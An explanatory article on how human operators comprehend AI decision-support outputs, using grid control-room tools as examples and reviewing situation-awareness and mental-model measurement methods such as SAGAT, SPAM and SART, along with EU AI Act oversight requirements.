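# How human operators comprehend the outputs of AI decision-support systems

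## What an operator has to understand

An AI decision-support system gives its operator a prediction, an alert, a ranking or a recommended action. The operator is responsible for the task and either makes the decision or can overrule it. Grid control rooms, hospitals, cockpits and military command posts use such systems. Operators have to understand both the situation and the system that advises them on it. Most of the terms for describing that understanding come from human factors, the study of how people work with technical equipment.

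### A recommendation in a grid control room

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has put a tool called GridOptions into its control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, December 2024) describes the first version. It covers a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where land is cheap and developers want to connect many new solar parks, so power flows in unfamiliar patterns and lines run closer to their limits. Congestion occurs when a line would have to carry more than its limit. One cheap remedy is to rearrange the connections inside substations. The lines that enter a substation attach to heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called the busbar coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically, and current then takes other routes through the network. On the evening before each business day, GridOptions shows the operator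 a set of strategies for nine substations. Each strategy sets the arrangement for every time step of the coming day and includes the line loadings expected from the forecasts.

On one day that Viebahn and colleagues show, the default strategy was to keep every coupler closed, which operators prefer when possible. This left lines overloaded for many hours in the N-1 calculation, which gives the load on the remaining lines if any one element of the grid failed. An alternative strategy switched two substations in the morning and removed the overloads in all but one time step. Suppose an operator on the evening shift sees both options on her screen and has to decide whether to take the alternative.

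A grid operator first needs to understand the state of the grid. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes what the job requires, drawing on a workshop with European grid, rail and air traffic organisations. The operator needs the present flows and the positions of the breakers to work out how much margin each line has. The limits are partly thermal (how much current a line can carry before it gets too hot) and partly a matter of voltage and stability. She also needs the forecasts of generation and demand, the maintenance schedule, and some idea of whether a storm or a protest might disrupt them. She has to know which switches are available, since some equipment needs time to cool down before it can switch again. She also has to know how long she has to decide on each action, which depends on the deadline and the action's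 lead time. For example, if an overloaded line will disconnect automatically at 14:00 and the remedy takes 20 minutes, she has until 13:40.

The operator also has to understand how the tool chooses strategies. It searches for good ones with a simplified load-flow calculation, and runs only those that pass this step through the full simulator that TenneT's operators already use. The search minimises line loading and the amount of switching, but not voltage deviations or redispatch, the practice of paying power plants to change their output. The tool marks switches that nobody can operate remotely, but the first version does not exclude strategies that need them. Viebahn and colleagues also concede that day-ahead data are usually flawed, because forecasts are uncertain. The strategy that comes out best is therefore best only by these criteria, on the previous evening's forecast, and among rearrangements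 of nine substations. The operator may well have information that the calculation lacked, which is one reason the final choice stays with her.

She can check some of this herself by opening a strategy in the dashboard and reading the hourly load on each line for each failure included in the calculation. This shows her whether the plan works on the forecast. It is much harder to see whether a better plan exists, because manual methods get more complex once two or three switching actions combine, according to *Network Topology Optimisation* from NESO, Britain's electricity system operator.

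The full GridOptions method produces 20 to 30 strategies a day. Viebahn and colleagues found that a new set every day could overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they apply it to a real grid. Because of this and the slow computation, TenneT started with a fixed shortlist, which it revises perhaps once a month after going through new strategies with the operators. Simple strategies still often cut the calculated loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. Viebahn and colleagues do not report any test of what the operators understood.

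### Decision support and automation

GridOptions recommends actions for a person to carry out, whereas automation in the stricter sense both selects an action and carries it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) places GridOptions at the cautious end of a range. In "AI-assisted full human control", the AI gathers and integrates information and may propose options, but a human carries out every action. In joint decision-making, human and AI can each observe, decide and act, so each needs to keep track of what the other is doing. In full AI-based control, the human starts autonomous functions and steps in when something fails. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, from Delft University of Technology, also describes the first AI tools in grid control rooms as still in the assistance mode.

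Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, has to keep generation and consumption in balance, and buys control energy to cover the difference. Its Optimizer began as a decision-support tool that the control room hardly used, partly because using it took so much time. *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner's post on the company's own blog, reports that Swissgrid turned the tool into an autopilot between January and May 2025. It now activates control energy without waiting for an operator, and the operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. An operator using decision support has to understand a recommendation before she acts on it, whereas one overseeing an autopilot has to notice, during or after the event, that an action was wrong. Some arrangements fall in between, such as the "management by consent" that Mussi and colleagues describe for air traffic control,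 where the AI acts once a human approves.

Viebahn and colleagues list GridOptions under artificial intelligence, although its first version relies on exhaustive calculation and optimisation, and machine learning appears only among the planned extensions. This usage is compatible with European law, since the classification of AI technologies in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) includes systems "based on search and optimisation". The type of AI still affects the operator's task, because an engineer can state an optimiser's criteria in a few lines, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

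### Three levels of situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's current knowledge of a changing situation. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, gave the standard definition in 1988, quoted in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). It has three levels. Level 1, perception of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", is knowing the present values and states that matter to the task. Level 2, comprehension of "their meaning", is knowing what they mean for the task. Level 3, projection of "their status in the near future", is knowing what will happen next, or what would happen if conditions changed.

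An operator with an AI adviser needs all three levels twice, once for the world and once for the AI. In the grid case the questions look like this:

| Level | About the grid | About the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How much current does each line carry, and which couplers are open? | Which forecast did the tool use, and from what hour? |
| Comprehension | Is the line overloaded, or would it be if a neighbouring line failed? | Why does the tool favour splitting these two substations? |
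| Projection | Will the overload return tomorrow when solar output peaks? | What will the tool recommend if load rises above the forecast? |

An operator can read everything on an accurate display correctly (the first level) and still not comprehend the situation (the second). Suppose two identical parallel power lines are the only route between two towns, and each is loaded to 60% of its limit. An operator who reads both figures correctly but concludes that all is well has not comprehended the situation, because the loss of either line would load the other to roughly 120% of its limit.

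The same gap exists in understanding the AI. The operator may know that the tool ranks the alternative strategy above the default, and may even be able to recite its scores. To comprehend the ranking, she has to know the reasons for it, for example that the default leaves one line overloaded whenever another fails, and that two switching operations are only a minor drawback by the tool's criteria. If she knows from a phone call that a crew will be working at one of the two substations tomorrow morning, she can then see that the drawback is greater than the tool's criteria make it.

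Projection of the AI's behaviour is probably the hardest of the six cells to fill from a screen. The National Academies' committee says people need to be aware of an AI system's projected actions, as well as its status, its goals, its confidence and the validity of its underlying data. GridOptions gives its users little direct help with projection. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that an operator cannot yet enter a plan of her own and compare it with the recommended ones, and Viebahn and colleagues list interactive load-flow calculations as future work. If load rose by a tenth at noon, the first version would probably offer no new kind of advice, since its strategies come from a fixed shortlist and it serves the evening analysis for the next day. An operator can only know this if she already knows how the tool works.

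### What lasts and what has to be renewed

An operator's mental model is her lasting set of beliefs about how a system works, what it can do and when it fails. Situation awareness, by contrast, is momentary. The National Academies' committee describes situation models that need dynamic updating within "more static and general mental models". In practice, according to Mussi and colleagues, training and explanation can convey a system's mechanics once, but the operator has to keep updating her knowledge of whatever depends on the situation.

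An operator's mental model supports her situation awareness by helping her decide where to look and how to interpret a reading. Suppose she believes, correctly, that GridOptions bases its calculations on the previous evening's forecasts. This belief is part of her mental model and stays true from month to month. In the morning she sees that fog has lifted two hours late and that solar output is far below the forecast, which is level 1 situation awareness. She needs both the belief and the observation to infer that the day's schedule assumes a solar peak that won't come, which is comprehension of the AI's output, and that the mid-morning switching may be unnecessary, which is projection.

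A wrong mental model causes harm in the same way. In the TenneT example, one time step stayed overloaded even under the better strategy. Two operators can read the red cell for that step correctly and still act differently. One who thinks the tool considers every remedy will conclude that nothing more can be done, while one who knows it considers only substation arrangements will call to ask about redispatch.

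Leyli-abadi and colleagues say an operator has to maintain several mental models, including models of the environment, the AI, her own strengths and weaknesses, and how her decisions affect other people's. Her model of the AI can become outdated because the AI can change. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that included a TenneT researcher, presents two new planning methods for the same kind of problem as GridOptions. They use four objectives, including the worst-case line loading under N-1 and the number of switching actions, whereas the first GridOptions had five. If TenneT brought such a planner into the control room, operators who had learned what the old tool tends to favour would have to learn what the new one favours. Systems that keep learning while in use would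 create the same problem more or less continuously.

Designers commonly try to help operators by adding explanations and confidence displays. An explanation gives the reasons for a particular output or describes how the AI produces outputs in general. A confidence display uses a number, word or graphic to show how likely an output is to be right. GridOptions partly explains its outputs with a side-by-side table of each strategy's advantages and disadvantages, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues list uncertainty quantification among the features it still lacks.

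### The duty to catch errors

Organisations keep a person in the decision because they expect her to catch the cases where the AI is wrong, and she can only do that by comparing its advice with something else she knows. Mussi and colleagues describe a scenario in which a grid operator trusts the AI's recommendations too much during an emergency and neglects a manual intervention on a congested line, and the failure cascades into a wide outage. Such overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong outputs, can go unnoticed for a long time if the outputs are usually right. Rejecting good advice also does harm. At Swissgrid, the control room staff were sceptical of the prototype at first because they had been activating control energy for decades.

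European law has made this expectation a requirement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest obligations short of a ban. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people who oversee it "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output". The system must also enable them to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much), disregard or override the output, and stop the system. In the terms above, the clause on capacities and limitations requires a mental model of the AI, and the clause on interpretation requires comprehension. The article does not mention projection by name, but operators need some expectation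 of how the system will perform to detect "unexpected performance".

These duties do not apply yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

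It is debatable whether a tool like GridOptions would count as high-risk. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity, and the 2026 amendment narrows that term to exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Saving redispatch costs seems to be optimisation, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out that congestion can also set off cascading failures and end in a large-scale blackout, and advice that affects that risk seems closer to a safety function.

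Even where Article 14 applies, it obliges the provider to make understanding possible but does not require anyone to show that a given operator understands. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts correct interpretation of outputs among the article's key requirements, and the difficulty, as its title indicates, is how to test for compliance. Mussi and colleagues, writing with the companies that would have to comply, say that how far human oversight is feasible remains an open question.

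## Measuring situation awareness

Researchers can measure a grid operator's situation awareness by asking her to rate it herself, having an expert watch her work, recording where she looks, or asking her questions with right and wrong answers. Most of the evidence on validity concerns the last method, especially the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988 for military pilots. In SAGAT, the researcher pauses a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, hides the displays, and asks her what was happening just before the pause.

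### A freeze-probe test from start to finish

Consider a hypothetical test in a control-room simulator, where operators use an AI tool that recommends switching actions much as GridOptions does. To prepare, the researcher first does a goal-directed task analysis. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes how the researcher interviews people who know the system and its operators' goals. She then uses the interviews to build a hierarchy linking goals to decisions and each decision to the information it requires at the three levels of situation awareness.

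In the grid case, one goal is to keep every line within its limit even if another element fails. To meet it, the operator may have to decide whether to split a substation before the midday solar peak. That decision requires knowing how heavily the lines are loaded now, which failure would overload which line, and how the loads will change as solar output rises. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, who compare 17 techniques in *Situation Awareness Measurement*, warn that this analysis is slow and needs long access to several experts. But a researcher who skips it may ask about things that no decision depends on, which an operator is right to ignore.

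The researcher next writes questions for each level, and each needs an answer that she can check:

| Level | Question | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How heavily loaded is line 4, to the nearest 10% of its limit? | The simulator's log at the moment of the freeze |
| Comprehension | Which line would exceed its limit if line 4 failed now? | A run of that failure from the frozen state |
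| Projection | With no switching, will the load on line 4 rise, fall or stay about the same over the next hour? | A copy of the simulation that runs on for an hour |

An expert with full knowledge of the scenario can supply the answers that the simulator can't. The level of a question also depends on the display. If the screen already lists the overload that each failure would cause, the comprehension question above only tests whether the operator read the list.

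*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews by Moens and colleagues, compiles the published advice on running a session. The operator first gets three to five practice trials. The first freeze comes at least three minutes into the scenario, and later ones follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each lasts at most two minutes and includes about 10 to 15 questions. In the invented test, the simulation stops at minutes 4, 9, 13, 19 and 24, and the operator answers nine questions each time, three per level. Random timing keeps her from memorising the screen just before a freeze. The researcher blanks the displays so that her answers show what she had in mind, not what she can read off the screen. After the questions, the simulation resumes where it stopped.

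The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record and gets these scores:

| Freeze | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 4 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Minute 9 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Minute 13 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Minute 19 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| Minute 24 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 14/15 | 8/15 | 5/15 |

The operator's average of 60% over all 45 questions hides large differences between the three levels. She scores 93% on reading the screen, 53% on understanding what the readings mean, and 33% on projecting what will happen next. If every projection question offered three options, as the one above does, guessing would yield about the same five out of fifteen, so her score would be no evidence that she can project. A colleague who got 9 out of 15 at every level would also average 60%, but she would be missing two readings in five and might need a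 clearer display. An average would also hide the effect of a redesigned screen that helped perception and hurt projection by the same amount.

Totals per level can also hide a poor result at a single freeze. At minute 19 this operator got only three of nine answers right, and the researcher would want to check the log for what happened just before, perhaps a burst of alarms. Moens and colleagues pass on the advice to avoid combining scores across freezes as well as across levels. But fifteen answers from one person are very few. Even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 8 out of 15 would run from about 30% to about 75%. Researchers therefore test many operators, and the results are more informative about a display or a training course than about any individual.

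### Putting the questions to the AI's behaviour

All the questions so far concern the grid. In 2020 Sanneman and Shah proposed a framework for designing and evaluating explanations that applies Endsley's levels to the AI's behaviour: what it did, why it did so, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances.

Sanneman and Shah distinguish two kinds of prediction within projection. In forward simulation, the user predicts how a change would affect the tool's output, such as whether it would still recommend splitting the substation if midday load were a tenth higher. In backward reasoning, she works out what change would produce a given output, such as how far the load would have to fall before the tool recommended leaving every coupler closed. Sanneman and Shah proposed using goal-directed task analysis to define what a given user needs to know, then testing her by freezing the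 task and asking questions, as in SAGAT. They did not run such a test themselves, but later experiments have used SAGAT-style questions to compare explanations.

Their worked example is an autonomous planetary rover. During a simulated drive, the researcher would ask the engineer monitoring the rover how much battery charge it has, how much power it needs to reach the next stop, and whether enough will remain for the scientific task there. These questions are useful, but an engineer could answer all three without knowing why the rover's software chose that stop. Some of the needs they list for the mission's scientist are more closely related to understanding an AI, such as knowing which features led the software to classify a rock as it did, and how it would classify the same rock in different light.

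The researcher can easily produce the answer key for two of the levels. She can look up what the AI recommended, and she can find out what it would recommend under a heavier load by rerunning it with that load. The AI's reasons are harder to establish. With an optimiser, she can read off how each option scored on each criterion, or remove a criterion and see whether the ranking changes. With a large neural network, she usually has to rely on an explanation method, whose account of the network may be wrong. An operator who repeats that account from the screen gets full marks even if it is wrong. If it is right, repeating it may only show that the operator perceived the text. Questions about what the AI would do under changed conditions largely avoid both problems, because the AI's actual output settles the answer and the operator can't have read it beforehand.

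### Probes without a freeze

Researchers have developed real-time probes partly because a control room on duty can't stop for two minutes. The standard form is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), designed for air traffic controllers. In the version that Salmon and colleagues describe, the researcher telephones the controller during the task, with the displays still on, and asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher. The time the controller takes to answer the phone indicates workload, and the time she then takes to give a correct answer measures situation awareness.

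The displays can stay on in SPAM because, unlike SAGAT, it counts knowing where to find information as part of situation awareness. Suppose a grid operator takes one second to say which of two lines is more heavily loaded, and seven seconds for another pair. She probably knew the first answer already, or knew exactly where to look, and had to search for the second. If she had never memorised the loads, she would get both questions wrong under SAGAT, even though knowing where to look is a large part of skill in a room full of screens.

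Response time is an imperfect measure of awareness because a busy operator answers slowly even if she knows the answer, and a cautious one double-checks. In many studies the operator first gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when she has time, so the questions arrive disproportionately in calm moments, when awareness may be at its best. Real-time probes also suit short questions with one-word answers, such as "Which line is more loaded?" A question like "Why did the tool rank this plan first?" takes so long to answer aloud that response time is a poor measure of awareness.

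### Ratings by the operator and by observers

Self-ratings need no simulator and no questions specific to the task. The best known is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire for the end of a session. It has ten items, which the operator rates from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands on her attention (how unstable, complex and variable the situation was), four concern the attention she could supply (arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity), and three concern her understanding (the quantity and quality of the information, and her familiarity with the situation). The score is

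SA = U − (D − S)

where U is the sum of the ratings for understanding, D the sum for demand and S the sum for supply. A shorter version has a single rating for each of the three.

Suppose two operators fill in the short version of SART after different shifts. Both rate their understanding and their supply of attention at 5. The first had a stormy night and rates demand at 6, which gives a score of 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. The second had a quiet Sunday and rates demand at 2, which gives 5 − (2 − 5) = 8. The second operator's score is twice as high, although both report the same understanding. Green and colleagues report that critics often fault SART for this reason, arguing that it measures mental workload more than situation awareness.

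Situation awareness tends to fall as workload rises. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that it fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. A workload questionnaire could therefore correlate somewhat with situation awareness without measuring it.

*A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) explains a more basic problem with all self-ratings. People don't know what they failed to notice, so they can't lower their ratings to reflect it. They also forget periods when their awareness was poor, and they tend to rate their awareness as good if the session ended well.

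In 2020 Endsley published a meta-analysis that compared self-ratings with SAGAT and SPAM results. According to Moens and colleagues, a few of the studies it covered found moderate correlations between SART and the probes, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley concluded that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload. She invented SAGAT, so she has a stake in this conclusion, and the lack of correlation could in principle mean that the probes are at fault, but other evidence supports her. SART scores rise and fall with scores on a standard workload questionnaire. In one study, participants answered true-or-false probes and said how sure they were of each answer. Those with higher SART scores were more confident and less accurate.

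Confidence is still worth measuring, as long as it isn't treated as a measure of understanding. An operator who wrongly believes she fully understands the situation has no reason to look again or question the tool. The Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA), developed for military command and control, records both an operator's answers and her confidence in them, so researchers can find the cases where she was confident but wrong.

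In observer ratings, an expert watches and judges an operator's situation awareness. With the Situation Awareness Behavioural Rating Scale, for example, an experienced soldier follows a platoon leader through an exercise and rates 28 behaviours from very poor to very good. In a control room, an observer could note whether an operator opens the list of failure calculations before she accepts a recommendation. This method works in the field and interrupts nobody, although people may behave differently when they know that someone is watching. The observer can see that the operator opened the list but has to guess what she understood from it. Raters in hospitals seem to find this hard. Moens and colleagues report that raters tend to agree less about situation awareness than about other non-technical skills, probably because they can see talking and coordination but cannot see understanding directly.

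### Eye-tracking and other physiological measures

An eye-tracker continuously records where an operator looks and for how long, without asking her any questions. If she accepted a recommendation without ever looking at the forecast, the researcher has good evidence that she didn't check the recommendation against it. But looking at the forecast doesn't prove that she took it in, because people can rest their eyes on something without registering it. Salmon and colleagues call this the "look but do not see" problem. At best, eye-tracking measures perception, not comprehension. Two operators may stare at the same red cell for three seconds, one because she has understood it and is considering what to do, the other because it makes no sense to her.

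*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 experiments that combined a physiological measure with a direct one such as SAGAT, SPAM or SART. The review found correlations between the direct measures and eye movements under conscious control, such as how often and how long people looked at something. Evidence on heart activity was mixed. Results for brain activity, recorded by electrodes on the scalp (EEG), were consistent but came from only three studies. Even the eye-movement results varied, as only four of ten studies in the review that used SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. Studies typically compute several such measures, so one significant result among them is weak evidence.

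A rising heart rate or a wider pupil can also come from stress, workload or a change in the lighting. Researchers cannot yet infer from any physiological signal what an operator believes about an AI's reasons. These signals are best used to show when something changed, for instance that an operator's attention moved away from the forecast shortly before the freeze at which her answers got worse.

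### How much evidence stands behind the scores

The main evidence on probes is *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), which compares SAGAT with SPAM across 243 studies. It defines sensitivity as the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference that the researchers had reason to expect, such as between good and poor displays or between experts and novices. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM, and 73% for other real-time probes. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well.

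According to Moens and colleagues, the 94% covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, separate analysis by level or question, and enough participants. Across all 152 studies in which Endsley could assess SAGAT's sensitivity, the figure was 85.5%. That still puts SAGAT ahead, but by less than the 94% suggests. Both figures assume that the expected differences were real, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find a difference. The drop from 94% to 85.5% does show that SAGAT is less sensitive when researchers take shortcuts, such as using one or two freezes instead of several, asking questions only at the end, or combining the results into a single score.

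Moens and colleagues searched five databases up to February 2025 for systematic reviews of how well these tools had been validated. They found 14 reviews, which covered 38 tools and more than 477 studies. For most of the tools, the evidence on validity, reliability or usability was limited. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, and they recommend it as current best practice, but they note that all the evidence presented for its validity came from two reviews by Endsley, who developed it. This is less serious than it sounds because those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different teams, but no one without a stake in SAGAT seems to have reviewed the evidence on the same scale.

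Researchers have studied reliability much less. Salmon and colleagues cite a study in which repeated tests gave very similar mean scores, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, but it involved only four fighter pilots. In a study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which is high when answers to different questions correlate, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7. A low alpha may be harmless here, because an operator can know the load on line 4 without knowing the state of a coupler across town, but it means that a few questions can't replace the rest.

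This evidence supports the procedure, but each study needs new questions. A researcher who writes fifteen questions about an AI's reasoning can't cite the 94% as evidence for them. She has to show that her questions distinguish people whose understanding should differ, such as engineers who built the tool and operators seeing it for the first time.

### What critics say about the probes

Stopping the task might alter the awareness the researcher wants to measure. Endsley found that none of the 11 studies that checked reported a negative effect of SAGAT on performance. SPAM, which its supporters had recommended as less disruptive, caused problems in 6 of the 15 studies that checked (40%). These findings answer much of this concern, but not all of it. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study human error in complex systems, argued in 1995 that the questions can act as reminders and change what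 people recall and consider relevant. An operator could perform just as well after a freeze and still know something she hadn't known before it. Moens and colleagues regard this as unresolved.

Another complaint is that blanking the screen makes SAGAT a memory test. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an operator may have understood something without being able to recall its less distinctive details. Endsley replies that people with better working memory don't do better on SAGAT, which they should if it mainly tested memory. That is a good reply for experienced people in familiar tasks, who remember what matters to them. It may be less convincing for an operator who has just seen a new AI tool's table of twenty strategies and, reasonably, hasn't memorized the numbers. Asking her for the third strategy's score would test her memory much more than asking whether the tool would still prefer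 that strategy if a line were out for maintenance.

Cueing affects both kinds of probe. An operator who has been asked about line 4 then watches it. Real-time probes are more vulnerable because the displays are in front of her and she can look at once. Researchers usually guard against cueing by drawing from a large pool of questions about the whole task, so that no single question reveals what is important. Questions about an AI are more likely to raise something the operator hadn't considered, and a large pool doesn't help with that. If she accepted a recommendation without thinking about it, she may work out a plausible reason for it when asked. Her correct answer then shows that she could have understood the recommendation, but it is weak evidence that she had understood it before the question.

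Some researchers object to the concept itself. The reasoning is circular if an investigator infers that a controller lost situation awareness from the fact that she overlooked a conflict between two aircraft, and then uses that loss to explain the oversight. Nguyen and colleagues come close to this circularity when they name loss of situation awareness as one of the main causes of accidents in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground. Such a crash is by definition unintended, so the statement adds little without separate evidence of what the crew knew. Sarter and Woods called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has warned that talk of "losing" it becomes a way to blame people after an accident.

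Many accident reports can fairly be criticized for inferring poor situation awareness from a bad outcome. This criticism applies less to a freeze probe, which pauses the task to question the operator, because the researcher records the answers before anyone knows how the episode will end. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance, which suggests that some operators score well and still fail, while others score badly and succeed.

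A subtler circularity remains in the validation work. SAGAT follows Endsley's three levels closely, and researchers often validate other tools against SAGAT or against the same three levels. Unsurprisingly, SAGAT then comes out as the best measure of situation awareness as Endsley defines it. Moens and colleagues accept that no measure is neutral between theories. One rival theory locates awareness in the whole system of people and equipment. An operator who can't say whether a coupler is open, but knows that her colleague is watching it, scores zero on that SAGAT question even though the system may be working well.

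Scoring a freeze probe also requires a correct answer, and questions about projection sometimes lack one. If the forecast gave line 4 an 80% chance of staying within its limit, an operator is right to expect that it will, even if the line overloads in the copy of the simulation. The researcher can instead ask the operator how likely an overload is and score the answer against many runs of the copy.

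Despite these disputes, researchers can still report the answers to each question separately. If most operators in a test can say what the tool recommended, but few can say what it would recommend with a line out of service, that is useful to know whether or not situation awareness is a sound theoretical construct. Others need to see the questions to judge such a result, so Moens and colleagues recommend that researchers always publish them.

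## Measuring an operator's mental model of the AI

An operator may never have put most of her lasting mental model of the AI into words, and researchers can infer it only from what she says or does. In *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) call the result an expressed mental model. It may omit things she knows and include things she made up on the spot.

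### Six kinds of test item

Consider a hypothetical tool that advises a grid operator every hour either to continue with the present arrangement of the substations or to switch to another. It works from the previous evening's forecast, and advises switching if the failure of one line would overload another. A researcher could use items like these:

| Method | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Predicting the output on a new case | "Here are the forecast and the line loads for 11:00 tomorrow. Will the tool advise 'continue' or 'switch'?" |
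| Predicting it after one change | "The tool advised 'continue' for this hour. What would it advise if the load on line 4 were a tenth higher?" |
| Choosing the nearest account | "Why did the tool advise 'switch'? (a) A line is over its limit now. (b) One failure would overload another line. (c) The voltage is too low. (d) Switching saves redispatch costs." |
| Thinking aloud | "Say whatever goes through your mind while you decide whether to follow this advice." |
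| Drawing or describing | "Draw what goes into the tool, what happens to it there, and what comes out." |
| Naming failures in advance | "On which of these ten days would you expect the tool's advice to be wrong?" |

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how well people could predict the answers of GPT-4, a large language model, when its input changed. Participants saw a yes/no question and the answer that a "robot" (GPT-4) had given, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down how they had made their prediction.

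Prediction scores depend a good deal on how the researcher alters the questions. Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models instead of people, and measured how much the models' predictions improved after they read explanations from GPT-4 or two others. The gain was about 30 percentage points for the weaker predictor and 15 for the stronger. The weaker one usually gained most on questions with a key word replaced, while the stronger one's largest gains included those on questions with a changed quantity, such as "all" to "some". A prediction score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how she chose the altered questions.

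Nearest-account items are quick to score, and the wrong options can be informative if they are based on real misconceptions. An operator who picks (c) probably thinks the tool considers voltage, which it doesn't. But recognising a good reason in a list is easier than producing one, and a neural network's actual reasons are hard to establish.

Asking people to think aloud shows what they attend to unprompted and avoids suggesting answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study of people who used ChatGPT to answer factual questions, the interviewer asked participants to "try to say everything that comes to your mind". If a participant fell silent, the interviewer asked what the correct answer was, how confident they were on a scale of 1 to 7, and what would make them more confident. Thinking aloud is weaker evidence about what people don't mention, since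 an experienced operator may use a belief without saying it.

A drawing can expose a false belief that no one thought to ask about. If the operator draws an arrow from the live measurements to the tool, she wrongly thinks it uses current data and will be too slow to doubt it when its forecast fails. Merry and colleagues list several similar methods, including interviews during a walk through the workplace and exercises in which people arrange concepts in space. All these methods take time, and two researchers may interpret the same drawing differently.

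Asking operators to predict where the AI will fail is the measure closest to their duty to catch errors. Researchers can score the predictions against the AI's past record, if enough mistakes have been recorded.

### Why raw prediction scores mislead

Suppose the tool advises "continue" in 80 of 100 test cases and "switch" in the other 20. Someone who has never seen the tool can answer "continue" every time and score 80%. An operator who scores 88% has done only slightly better than that. The usual correction is

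corrected score = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

where the base rate is the share of the most common output. Constant guessing now scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The operator with 88% gets (0.88 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.4, so she has covered 40% of the distance between constant guessing and perfect prediction.

The corrected score can still hide what an operator knows. Suppose she got 88 of 100 cases right by predicting 79 of the 80 "continue" cases but only 9 of the 20 "switch" cases. A colleague predicts 18 of the 20 "switch" cases but wrongly expects "switch" in 24 of the others. He has 74 right answers and a corrected score of −0.3, lower than if he had always predicted "continue", even though he correctly predicts 90% of the "switch" cases compared with her 45%. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for each output.

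An expert can also predict an AI well without knowing anything about it. Suppose the tool's advice is right in 90% of cases, and a very good operator works out the best action herself and assumes the tool will agree. She scores 90%, or 0.5 after the correction, which beats the operator who had learned something about the tool. Hong and Roth told their participants to predict the robot's answer, not give their own opinion, but an instruction can't stop people from falling back on what they know. The remedy is to include enough cases in which the AI errs and score them separately, because the expert in this example would get all of them wrong.

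Items with a changed input have their own base rate, the share of changes that leave the output the same. If a heavier load alters the tool's advice in only 3 of 10 items, an operator who always repeats the original advice scores 70%. Hong and Roth call this habit anchoring, and they measured how often the language models that stood in for people reused the first answer.

### Learning where an AI fails

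In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn an AI's error boundary from experience alone. They hired 25 workers per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In a game set on an assembly line, a simulated AI called Marvin judged whether each passing object was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The rule for defects was random, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could get a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

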